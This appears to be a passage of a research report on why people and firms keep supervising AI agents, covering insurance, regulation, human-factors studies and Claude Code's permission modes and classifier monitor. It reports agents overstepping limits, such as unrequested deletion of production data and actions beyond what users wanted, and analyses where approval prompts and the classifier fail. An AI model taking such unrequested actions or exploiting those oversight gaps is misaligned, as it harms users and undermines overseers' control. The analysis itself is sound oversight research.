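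Where an exclusion does apply, it can greatly raise the success rate an operator requires before it stops checking an agent's work. Suppose an error leads to a $500,000 claim, of which an insured company pays the first $5,000. Ignoring any later rise in premiums, that company can stop checking when the agent's success rate passes 98.75%. Without insurance, it has to keep checking until the rate passes 99.9875%. Showing that the agent has reached the required rate takes 240 error-free runs with insurance and 24,000 without it, even though the agent is equally dangerous in both cases and its errors harm the same people.

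Adding a human reviewer may not restore insurance cover, because the ISO exclusion depends on whether generative AI contributed to the loss. Courts have not settled how broadly it applies. An operator who can't get cover by supervising an agent more closely may decide not to use the agent at all. Big "I" reports a prediction that insurers will eventually make exceptions for AI use that companies disclose and auditors can examine. Such exceptions would give operators a financial reason to supervise well.

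### Rules that require a person

The law requires some operators to involve people. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Under Article 26, whoever uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

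These duties have not yet taken effect. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 14 therefore can't have required any of the human involvement in the usage data so far, though some companies may have been preparing for it. However, the EU's data protection law has since 2018 limited decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects.

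Developers also require human review for some uses of their models. The Anthropic usage policy that took effect in September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review Claude's output before it reaches consumers in fields such as law, healthcare and insurance. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, credit and medicine.

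### The dispute over mandatory approval

Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action an agent takes, arguing that they "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It points out that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. It argues that rules should focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when necessary.

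This evidence shows how experienced users prefer to supervise agents, but not which method prevents more harm. Most of these users were programming, where they could often undo a mistake they noticed late. Interrupting an agent doesn't help once it has sent a payment to the wrong person. Anthropic also sells agents, so it benefits if customers find them less tedious to use.

One argument for fixed approvals is that regulators can verify them. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes a checkpoint, where work always stops at a set step, from escalation, where the agent decides when to ask for help. An auditor can confirm that every decision about a welfare benefit went through a checkpoint. Escalation interrupts people less, but it depends on the agent recognising when it needs help, and an agent that makes a serious mistake may not recognise that it does.

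People may also want a human decision for its own sake. Safin and Balta cite research in which people considered decisions less fair when officials fully delegated them to AI than when a person took part. People could still feel this way even if the AI never made a mistake.

However, a signature at a checkpoint doesn't show that the signer checked the work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they can make faulty systems look legitimate while shifting responsibility to front-line staff. He recommends that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

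The rules differ less than this dispute suggests. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve every action, and its emphasis on people being able to understand, override and stop a system resembles Anthropic's recommendations. Its strictest requirement is for remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Anthropic's own usage policy also requires a fixed review when the stakes are high enough.

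A rule could require approval only for irreversible actions, which made up 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Someone would still have to identify them reliably before the agent acted.

### Costs that respond to danger

If the agent became safer while wages, contracts and laws stayed the same, only some of these reasons for holding back would weaken.

| Reason for holding back | Would a safer agent change it? |
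| --- | --- |
| Expected loss from errors | Yes, although the operator may ignore losses that fall on other people |
| Price of each check | No, it depends on wages and on how easy the work is to test |
| Waiting for a more useful model | No, a perfectly safe agent can still be worth postponing |
| Waiting to learn whether the agent causes harm | Yes, once there is evidence |
| Fear of blame | Partly: fewer accidents mean less blame, but who takes it depends on publicity and on who was nearby |
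| Blanket insurance exclusion | No, although a premium based on the system's record would change |
| Legal duty to involve a person | No, the duty depends on what the system is for |

Lawmakers considered danger when they chose which uses to regulate, since a mistake in hiring or medicine can do serious harm. But the same duty applies to a dependable hiring system and an erratic one, so it adds friction to deploying even the dependable one.

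The timing of a change in supervision can help show why a company made it. If a company starts reviewing all of its AI agent's payments when its insurance renews with an AI exclusion, the agent may be working exactly as before, but the company is now responsible for more of any loss. If the reviews start after the agent has paid the wrong supplier, the company is responding to the agent's mistake.

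## Why people decline automation that would do better

People turn down automation that would do better even when wages, contracts and insurance, which can make refusal sensible, give them no reason to. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, documented this long before AI agents existed. Their laboratory experiments are useful here because they can compare the person and the machine on the same task.

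### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people interact with automation. Use is an operator's own decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, as when someone stops watching a machine that still needs watching. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who have to work with it. The operator, like Uber's safety driver, is then left with whatever the engineers couldn't automate.

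Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. If a manager installs an alarm that rings all day, the staff will probably start ignoring it. If the manager gives someone nothing to do except watch a screen, that person will probably stop looking. In both cases the operator makes the visible mistake, but training the operator won't help much if the job stays the same.

To call a refusal disuse, we have to know that the machine would have done better, which Anthropic's usage data can't show.

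### Betting against a better machine

Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describe experiments in which students looked at about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma. About half the slides contained a soldier in some degree of camouflage, and each slide appeared for three-quarters of a second. After recording whether they had seen a soldier and how confident they were, the students saw the answer from a "contrast detector", which they understood to be a computer program that scanned the picture for signs of a person.

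After the last slide, some students learned how many errors they and the detector had made. All the students then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly selected slides, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Among those who had learned that the detector was far better, 81% chose their own answers.

The students explained their choices in writing. In one experiment, nearly a quarter said they trusted the detector less than themselves. Others thought it was fairer to be paid for their own work, and one wrote that "anything earned should be based on how well I did or didn't do". In another group, whose detector had made about as many errors as they had, 71% correctly pointed out that switching wouldn't earn them more, so their choice wasn't disuse.

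The stakes were also tiny. A student who is right 80% of the time and bets on himself over a detector that is right 90% of the time gives up an average of one correct answer in ten, worth 50 cents. Plenty of people would pay that to be judged on their own performance. Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that disuse is more of a problem in combat, where a mistake can be lethal, and mention Gulf War soldiers who said they had turned off their automated systems. But we don't know whether those soldiers would have done better with the systems on.

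In another experiment, students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. They knew it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. The students' error rate was 27% when the detector was wrong and 13% when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that students were more likely to go wrong by relying on the detector than by ignoring it.

That is true of the rates, but a good detector is rarely wrong, so students have few chances to make a mistake by following it. The next table assumes that the two average rates applied at every level of accuracy.

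| Detector's accuracy | Slides where students erred with a wrong detector | Slides where students erred despite a correct detector | All errors | Errors if they had always copied the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 10.8% | 7.8% | 18.6% | 40% |
| 75% | 6.8% | 9.8% | 16.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 11.7% | 14.4% | 10% |

Students were right to rely on their own judgment with the worst detector, but they would have made fewer errors with the best one by copying its answer every time. Most of their mistakes with the best detector came from overruling it when it was right.

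Still, the students relied on the detector much more when its answer came first. Accepting an answer already on the screen takes little effort, whereas someone who has already committed to an answer may see each disagreement as the machine's mistake. The order may not be the whole explanation, since one experiment measured 200 separate judgements and the other a single bet at the end, and Dzindolet and colleagues call the comparison indirect evidence. But the bet alone would suggest that students distrusted machines, while the other experiment alone might suggest that they trusted machines too much. A permission prompt resembles the arrangement that encouraged reliance, because it also shows the agent's proposal first.

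### Misjudging the machine and declining it anyway

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, identified three mistakes operators can make. They may not realise they have a choice, like a programmer who never opened the settings. They may misjudge which option is better, which is an appraisal error. Or they may know which option is better and choose the other anyway, which the researchers called an action error and later an intent error.

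A lawyer makes an appraisal error when she thinks she finds more relevant cases than an agent but actually finds fewer. If she has seen the comparison and accepts that the agent finds more, but still does the search herself, she is making an intent error.

Appraisal errors can arise because people tend to overestimate their own ability, or because they begin with unrealistic expectations of the machine. Before starting, students in one of the Army experiments predicted that the detector would make about 14 errors on 200 slides and that a human helper would make about 46. Anyone who expects 93% accuracy from a machine will be disappointed by 85%, even if people manage only 75%.

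Accurate feedback should correct an appraisal error, but it can't inform someone who declines the machine despite already knowing it is better. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce used feedback to help separate the two errors in a 2007 experiment on a similar detection task. Feedback reduced disuse but didn't eliminate it, so they argued that training has to address both.

In 2009, Beck, McKinney and colleagues studied competition with the machine as a possible source of intent errors. They called this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who beat a steam drill and died from the effort. People who see a machine as a rival may refuse its help even when they have good evidence that it would do better.

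"Intent error" is a slightly unfair name because it assumes that the operator cares only about the result. A student who wants to earn the coupons personally has not made a mistake. A surgeon who turns down a better system in order to do the operation personally is harder to defend, because the patient bears the added risk. The 81% figure also doesn't separate students who believed the feedback and declined anyway from those who doubted it.

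### Alarms that are nearly always false

Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common reason people underuse automation. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate, or how common the danger is.

Suppose an alarm detects 99% of dangerous situations and goes off in only 5% of safe ones. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, then 100,000 situations produce these results:

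| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are real, or about 2%. In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and r the base rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

dr / (dr + f(1 − r))

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. Even at 5%, about half the alarms would be real in a place where one situation in 20 was dangerous. Operators can therefore have good reason to ignore a detector in one building and act on its alarms in another.

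Designers accept so many false alarms because a missed danger can be a disaster. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and says it can make operators respond more slowly or less often, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. The calculation above does not exaggerate how common false alarms are. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites estimates that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant. In West African upper airspace, experts reviewed 315 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close and classified 313 as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024).

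An operator may correctly learn from such a record that the next alarm is probably false, but whether to ignore it also depends on the cost of investigating and the loss that a response could prevent. If 2% of alarms are real, an investigation costs $50, and responding to a real alarm prevents a $5,000 loss, then each investigation prevents an average of $100 in losses. The operator should keep investigating, even though 49 out of 50 alarms are false. If the loss is only $1,000, the average falls to $20 and the operator should stop.

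People learn the first half of this calculation from experience much better than the second, because they hear false alarms every day but may never see the disaster. In April 2016 three fishermen drowned off Scotland when their boat flooded. The crew had switched off the flood alarm because false alarms kept waking them, as *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* recounts. The alarm was presumably usually false, but missing a real flood was far worse than losing sleep.

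The cry-wolf effect doesn't always appear. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts in American air traffic control. Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to real ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded.

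This is less surprising given that more than half of those alerts were real, a far better record than 2%, and that controllers could check each one against the aircraft on their screens. Their early responses also make nuisance alerts harder to count, because a controller who has already solved the problem may not respond to an alert about a real danger. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in the same kind of airspace were nuisance alerts, using evidence that included how often and when controllers responded.

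Experiments with drivers are also mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds whether or not the system was highly reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which more false alarms barely changed compliance. Ignoring alerts can even help people with their other tasks. In Wickens and Colcombe (2007), student pilots using a traffic display complied less when it gave more false alerts, but they performed better on their simulated flying task.

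When people ignore an alarm, that is evidence that it often goes off for nothing, but they may know very little about how often it misses a real problem. For example, a cook may ignore a smoke detector because toast sets it off, even if it would also detect a fire.

### How well trust matches performance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse.

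Trust in a system that does several jobs can be well calibrated on average but wrong for each job. Suppose an agent handles 95% of invoices correctly but only 65% of contracts, and an accountant who gives it equal numbers of both trusts it to be right 80% of the time. That matches the agent's overall accuracy, but the accountant will check too many invoices and too few contracts. The accountant's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means judging each of a system's functions separately and adjusting trust when performance changes. They also describe resolution, which is how much trust varies with capability. Someone whose trust has poor resolution trusts a mediocre system almost as much as an excellent one.

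Trust can be based on a system's past performance, an understanding of how it works, or a belief about what its designers intended. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. An operator who knows only that an agent has succeeded 50 times has little basis for deciding whether to keep using it after it fails, but could reasonably continue if they understood that the failure was caused by an expired password.

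Someone may trust a system and still not use it, because they don't have time to set it up or because doing so would take more effort than it saves. Lee and See therefore distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An outsider can't infer distrust from a usage log alone.

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied trust in automation using a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. Participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days and could operate each of its three subsystems by hand or automate it. One subsystem failed from time to time under either kind of control. Trust in the automation fell after a failure and recovered gradually, but Dzindolet and colleagues report that participants rarely changed which subsystems they had automated, even after failures.

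People's use of the automation depended on how much they trusted it relative to their confidence in running the plant by hand, which seems to be part of the explanation. If trust falls from 80 to 65 on a 100-point scale while self-confidence stays at 60, the operator still has reason to leave the automation on. A further fall to 55 would give the operator reason to switch to manual control, though the effort of switching can delay the change. A small failure can therefore sometimes cause a large change in use, while a large one causes none. For the same reason, a confident expert may decline an agent that a beginner accepts, even if they agree about how good it is.

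### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named a related reaction "algorithm aversion". Their participants could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example of how well business students would do. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't, even though it had outperformed the human forecasters.

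People who expected a nearly perfect model were right to think less of it after seeing it make mistakes, but wrong to switch to an alternative that made more. In a later study, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. So people may accept a better system if they can keep some control over it.

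In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. People often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combines such studies to explain the disagreement. According to MIT Sloan, it covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI for tasks, such as forecasting a product's sales, where it seemed more capable than a person and personal treatment seemed unnecessary. Jackson Lu, a co-author, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer a human if either condition isn't met.

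A general dislike of machines is therefore a poor explanation for most refusals. But the first condition concerns how capable AI seems, as rated by a group of coders for each setting, not how capable it is. If people avoid an AI system because they wrongly believe that a person would do better, the framework predicts their behaviour correctly even though they are making an appraisal error. The second condition has little to do with safety. A patient may want a doctor who considers their particular circumstances even if an AI system makes fewer mistakes.

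The average aversion is also small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants in consumer research and found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of people would rate an AI below the average rating for the human alternative, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. They found that resistance varied with the setting and with what researchers called the AI, was changing quickly, and often resulted from how researchers had studied it.

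*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) analysed 287 results from over 119,000 people and found that acceptance of an AI system depends on its capability, its role and how human it seems. Some of these influences would hold back a safe system as much as an unsafe one. For example, a different name or a friendlier voice might change how many people use an agent without changing how often it deletes the wrong file.

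### Experiments on delegating to AI

Most of these studies asked whether people would take a machine's advice or prefer its forecast to a person's. Delegating a task also lets the machine act. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested both advice and delegation with 243 people, who played a bargaining game in groups of three. Players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same language model. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on moves the player had drafted, and a delegate made moves that the player could not veto.

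When asked which they would use again, 44% of players chose the advisor, 19% the delegate, and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them. Yet only groups with access to the delegate seemed to gain more from trading than groups without AI. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to players filtering the AI's advice. Players with an advisor often changed or ignored good suggestions and went back to cautious trades, such as swapping one chip for one chip.

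The players' preference may not have been a mistake. The delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant once Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help, and the comparison groups without AI came from an earlier study. The delegate's better offers also improved trading for the whole group, so part of the gain went to other players, and the estimated gain per individual was smaller and less certain. Players with an advisor had less time to think, because the model took about 10 seconds of a 60-second turn to respond. One player who rejected all three forms of help wrote, "I feel I can make better decisions on my own", and had little reason to believe otherwise, because the instructions deliberately didn't mention that the AI was better than people at the game.

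Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave people better evidence. Their 240 participants did ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let a simulated AI system answer, then saw the correct answer. The system was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

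Participants delegated more when they thought the system was accurate. With that belief held constant, they delegated less when they were confident in themselves. Their beliefs moved in the right direction after each round, but only about half as far as the laws of probability required. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task rating the system 10 points higher started the next one rating it about 3 points higher, although success at checking grammar is weak evidence of skill at planning a trip.

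Slow learning matters more when systems improve quickly. Suppose someone has watched an agent succeed on 12 of 20 tasks, and then a new model replaces it that succeeds on 95%. If they treat the old and new models as the same system, they will need to see about 27 more tasks before their estimate of its success rate reaches 80%. If they update at half the proper rate, they will need about 90. In ordinary work they may need far more, because few people find out the right answer after every task. If they stop using the agent, they won't learn anything about how well it performs.

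This doesn't fit neatly with algorithm aversion, in which people react too strongly to mistakes. But the figure of one half is an average over successes and mistakes, so people may still have reacted more to some kinds of evidence than others. The AI system was also simulated, and nobody stood to lose much if it was wrong.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each judged nine of 45 tasks that an agent might do in their own lives. They said they were more willing to hand over communication and travel than health or professional work. They often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they stayed involved or made the final decision. Those who trusted the agent, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who thought they would lose something fulfilling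 wanted less. Privacy concerns made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for the other factors.

Wheeler and colleagues also cite an audit of 844 tasks in 104 occupations. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. This gap resembles the lag that AI developers describe, but "technically necessary" leaves out most of what the survey respondents cared about. For example, a person who enjoys writing to friends has no reason to delegate it to an agent, even one that writes better letters.

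### When declining is a mistake

Declining automation is a mistake if the automation would do better at what the operator wants and the available evidence shows this. The students who bet on themselves made this mistake if they only wanted coupons. Zhu's players probably didn't, because they had played one game with each form of help and didn't know which was best.

Declining automation is reasonable if the operator has seen the system fail on similar work, even if it would have succeeded this time. After 49 false alarms, a nurse can reasonably doubt the 50th even if it turns out to be real, though she may still be wrong not to check. But if an engineer gave up on an agent because it kept breaking the build and now refuses to try its successor, that may be disuse rather than a reasonable inference from experience.

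When people decline automation because they reasonably infer from its failures that they shouldn't rely on it, their refusal is evidence about safety only if those failures were dangerous. Other people make intent errors, which means they decline a system even after learning that it does better than they do. These refusals slow deployment but don't indicate whether the system is safe, because someone who would refuse a better system would presumably refuse a worse one too.

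The Army experiment suggests that a user's rejection of a detector may be only weak evidence that the detector is worse than the user. In the experiment, 81% of students rejected a detector that was far better than they were. Even if every student rejected a worse one, rejection would be only 1.23 times as common. Suppose one detector in ten is worse than its user. Learning that a user rejected it would raise the chance that it is worse from 10% to about 12% at most. Acceptance could be much stronger evidence that the detector is better. If 19% of people accept a better detector and only 1% accept a worse one, learning that someone accepted it would cut the chance that it is worse from 10% to about 0.6%.

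## Permission prompts and default settings

Unlike the students who bet on themselves, many people who use an AI agent never choose how closely to supervise it. They just keep the product's default settings. Claude Code is a well-documented example, since Anthropic changed its default in 2026 and published data on how people behaved before and after.

### An agent that asks first

Under Claude Code's original default, which Anthropic now calls Manual mode, it can read a project's files without asking for approval. It stops before most actions that would change a file, run a command or reach the network, and shows the programmer the proposed action. The programmer can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell Claude Code not to ask again about actions of that kind. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes five other modes.

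| Mode | What runs without asking | What Anthropic suggests it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Reading files in the project | Sensitive work and unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and common file commands | Code the user is reviewing along the way |
| Plan | Reading, while Claude prepares a plan | Exploring a project before changing it |
| Auto | Nearly everything, with an automated check | Long tasks |
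| Don't ask | Reading and tools the user approved in advance (the rest fails) | Locked-down scripts |
| Bypass | Nearly everything, with no check | Isolated environments only |

Switching from Manual to Bypass takes the user from approver to observer on the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues.

Developers often work in a permission mode that somebody else chose. A team can store its permission rules alongside its code so that every developer gets them, as Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains, and an administrator can set the mode for a whole company. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, quote a developer whose agents another team had configured. A second developer used the default mode and had "not messed around with the configurations too much".

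### An automated check in place of the user

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026. On 14 August it began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in late October it extended the change to most of its other apps on those plans. By the start of December, the latest version of Claude Code defaulted to auto mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on all plans. People who had already chosen a different default kept it.

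In auto mode, Claude Code lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later through version control. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second model that compares the proposed action with what the user asked for. The classifier doesn't receive Claude's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision.

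The classifier first makes a quick judgement that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has stopped. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second pass cut this to 0.4%. Claude usually responds to a block by looking for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

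Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article Anthropic published to promote auto mode. Newer models and bigger tasks may explain some of the increase, but most of it presumably comes from removing the prompts. This suggests that the old default gave Claude a good deal less autonomy than users were willing to grant.

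The old permission prompts slowed users down, but Anthropic couldn't have removed them a year earlier and kept the same protection, because it hadn't built the classifier. Part of the lag therefore lasted until the developer had a better safeguard. The change also complicates any later study of autonomy, since Claude Code's turns could have become longer after August even if no user trusted Claude more.

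### How people respond to prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval.

Even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test how people respond to a command they should refuse, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

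Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reported how often one blocked a command that the other allowed, which is enough to reconstruct the full results.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

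Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only about 5% of the 116 it missed, so the two apparently tended to miss the same commands. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. A safety case that counted the person and the classifier as independent barriers would overstate the protection.

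Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like fatigue, although those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than people working on their own projects, though knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes can be hard to distinguish from helpful work. In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and auto mode missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

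The 89% score in the tester study means little without a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate from March is reassuring, but it comes from an earlier version and from Anthropic staff.

Anthropic set out to show that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and the study supports that quite strongly. It doesn't show that auto mode is as safe as someone who reads every command. In March, Anthropic conceded that for such a person the change was "arguably a regression", and in August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. (Production systems are the ones customers rely on.)

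### Why people refuse more in some settings

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones.

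Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, described in plain language instead of as computer commands. More than a third of those actions went too far, so problems were much easier to find than they are for a programmer who sees hundreds of harmless commands for each dangerous one. The two studies also involved different kinds of judgement, because buying a lounge pass isn't dangerous and some travellers would welcome it. Still, the contrast suggests that the low figure in Anthropic's study reflects the task people faced as much as any general inability to supervise.

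A second group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, and participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

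Recruitment for this group continued after random assignment had ended, so the comparison between groups is weaker than in a fully randomised experiment, but the pattern within the group doesn't depend on that comparison. People who set "ask" rules usually said yes later, so counting those rules would make them seem more reluctant to grant autonomy than they were. The 16 "never" rules were firmer refusals, and ten of them concerned private data.

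### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how much harm Claude had done and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

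Auto mode was still optional, so these users chose when to use it, and some people deliberately turn it off for their riskiest work. Vorwerck interviewed Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who uses auto mode for most tasks but approves each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, and auto mode will look safer than it is.

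The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how often each mode's sessions were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, then out of 100,000 sessions in each mode, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be flagged and involve serious harm, which reverses the result. The order changes whenever auto mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. There is no particular reason to think they are, but without the flag rates we can't compare the risk of an ordinary session between the two modes.

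Manual mode also doesn't guarantee that a person saw the harmful command, because many users had written rules that let broad classes of commands run without a prompt. The 6.3% is therefore best understood as a result for Manual mode as people used it, including any exceptions they had added.

Gusto's own data is weaker evidence. Auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, which both companies present as a sign that the classifier is useful. But mistakes alone could produce that rate, since a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions would block at least one in about 10% of sessions with 25 harmless actions. Kunsman's report that the blocks he saw made sense is more informative than the rate.

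### Users who grant too much

Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in Bypass mode, so some users were giving it more autonomy than Anthropic advised. Anthropic accepts the use of Bypass in isolated environments, where some of those sessions presumably ran, so the share that went against its advice was probably below 25%. By June, 62% of users had either used Bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking for approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

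Auto mode reduces the agent's freedom for people with such broad rules, because it sets those rules aside and sends the commands to the classifier. The new default therefore loosened control for people who had been answering every prompt and tightened it for people who had found ways to avoid prompts. Averaging across all users would hide this difference, since average autonomy could match what the agent can safely handle even if half the users granted too little and the other half too much.

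The prompts seem to have caused some of the excess. Anthropic says that Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that staff hated approving prompts but that the company considered skipping them too dangerous. He had started building his own tool to approve routine actions and send sensitive ones to a person.

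A strict default can therefore provide less protection than it appears to. If a quarter of sessions have no review and reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, they catch about 10% overall, assuming dangerous commands are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed sessions. A looser default that people leave switched on could easily provide more protection.

### How developers describe their own supervision

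Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, planned the work with it and reviewed the results. They rarely watched it while it ran, and most looked at its reasoning only when something seemed wrong, such as an unusually long run.

They also divided jobs into small pieces so that they could check each result and the agent had fewer decisions to get wrong. This may help explain why so many Claude Code turns are short. They worked this way partly because agents are unreliable. One developer had found that an agent left alone on a large project made inconsistent decisions. But dividing the work is also a way to produce code that a person can read, which would be useful even if the agent never made a mistake.

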